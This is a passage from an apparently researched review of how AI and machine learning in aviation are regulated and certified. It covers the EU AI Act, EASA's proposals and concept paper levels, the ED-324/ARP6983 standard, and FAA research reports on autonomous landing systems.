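The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act is binding law that entered into force on 1 August 2024, with obligations that apply in phases. Its Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation, and EASA is writing the detailed aviation requirements. In the meantime, ordinary certification rules apply. For example, manufacturers of large aeroplanes must already identify the operating and environmental conditions in which the aircraft will fly.

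EASA's detailed specifications for trustworthy AI are still proposals, which it published on 10 November 2025 as NPA 2025-07. EASA expects them to maintain the current level of safety. They are meant to be general, and *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to bring them into the rules for each area of aviation. EASA's conference paper for September 2026 lists the first proposal but does not mention the second.

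EASA's main guidance on machine learning, Issue 2 of its Concept Paper (March 2024), is advisory. Its objectives call for monitoring both the range and the distribution of inputs, which comes close to an official request for novelty monitors but does not specify a method. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (February 2026) notes that there are still no regulatory guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting those objectives.

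Issue 2 covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that acts under human oversight (Level 2). Balduzzi and colleagues place pilot assistance at Level 1 and autonomous landing at Levels 2 to 3, so Issue 2 does not cover the most automated landings. On 3 June 2026, EASA released a proposed Issue 03 that adds Level 3, in which the human may be remote or absent, and accepted comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

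Industry is writing its own standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, for the development and assurance of aircraft systems that use machine learning. A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, formed in 2019, is developing it. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025, and SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. But EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that month, still listed the standard as under development. Such standards are normally voluntary, although regulators can accept them as a way to comply with their rules. EUROCAE also plans to publish a report on human factors at the end of 2026 and supporting information for ED-324 in mid-2027.

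The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has published two research reports directly relevant to this problem, but neither is binding. Balduzzi and colleagues' report states that it is not FAA policy. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), published in June, reviews current verification methods and describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence. F3269-21 is already available as a voluntary standard, but a manufacturer would still have to agree with the regulator on how to apply it to a landing network.
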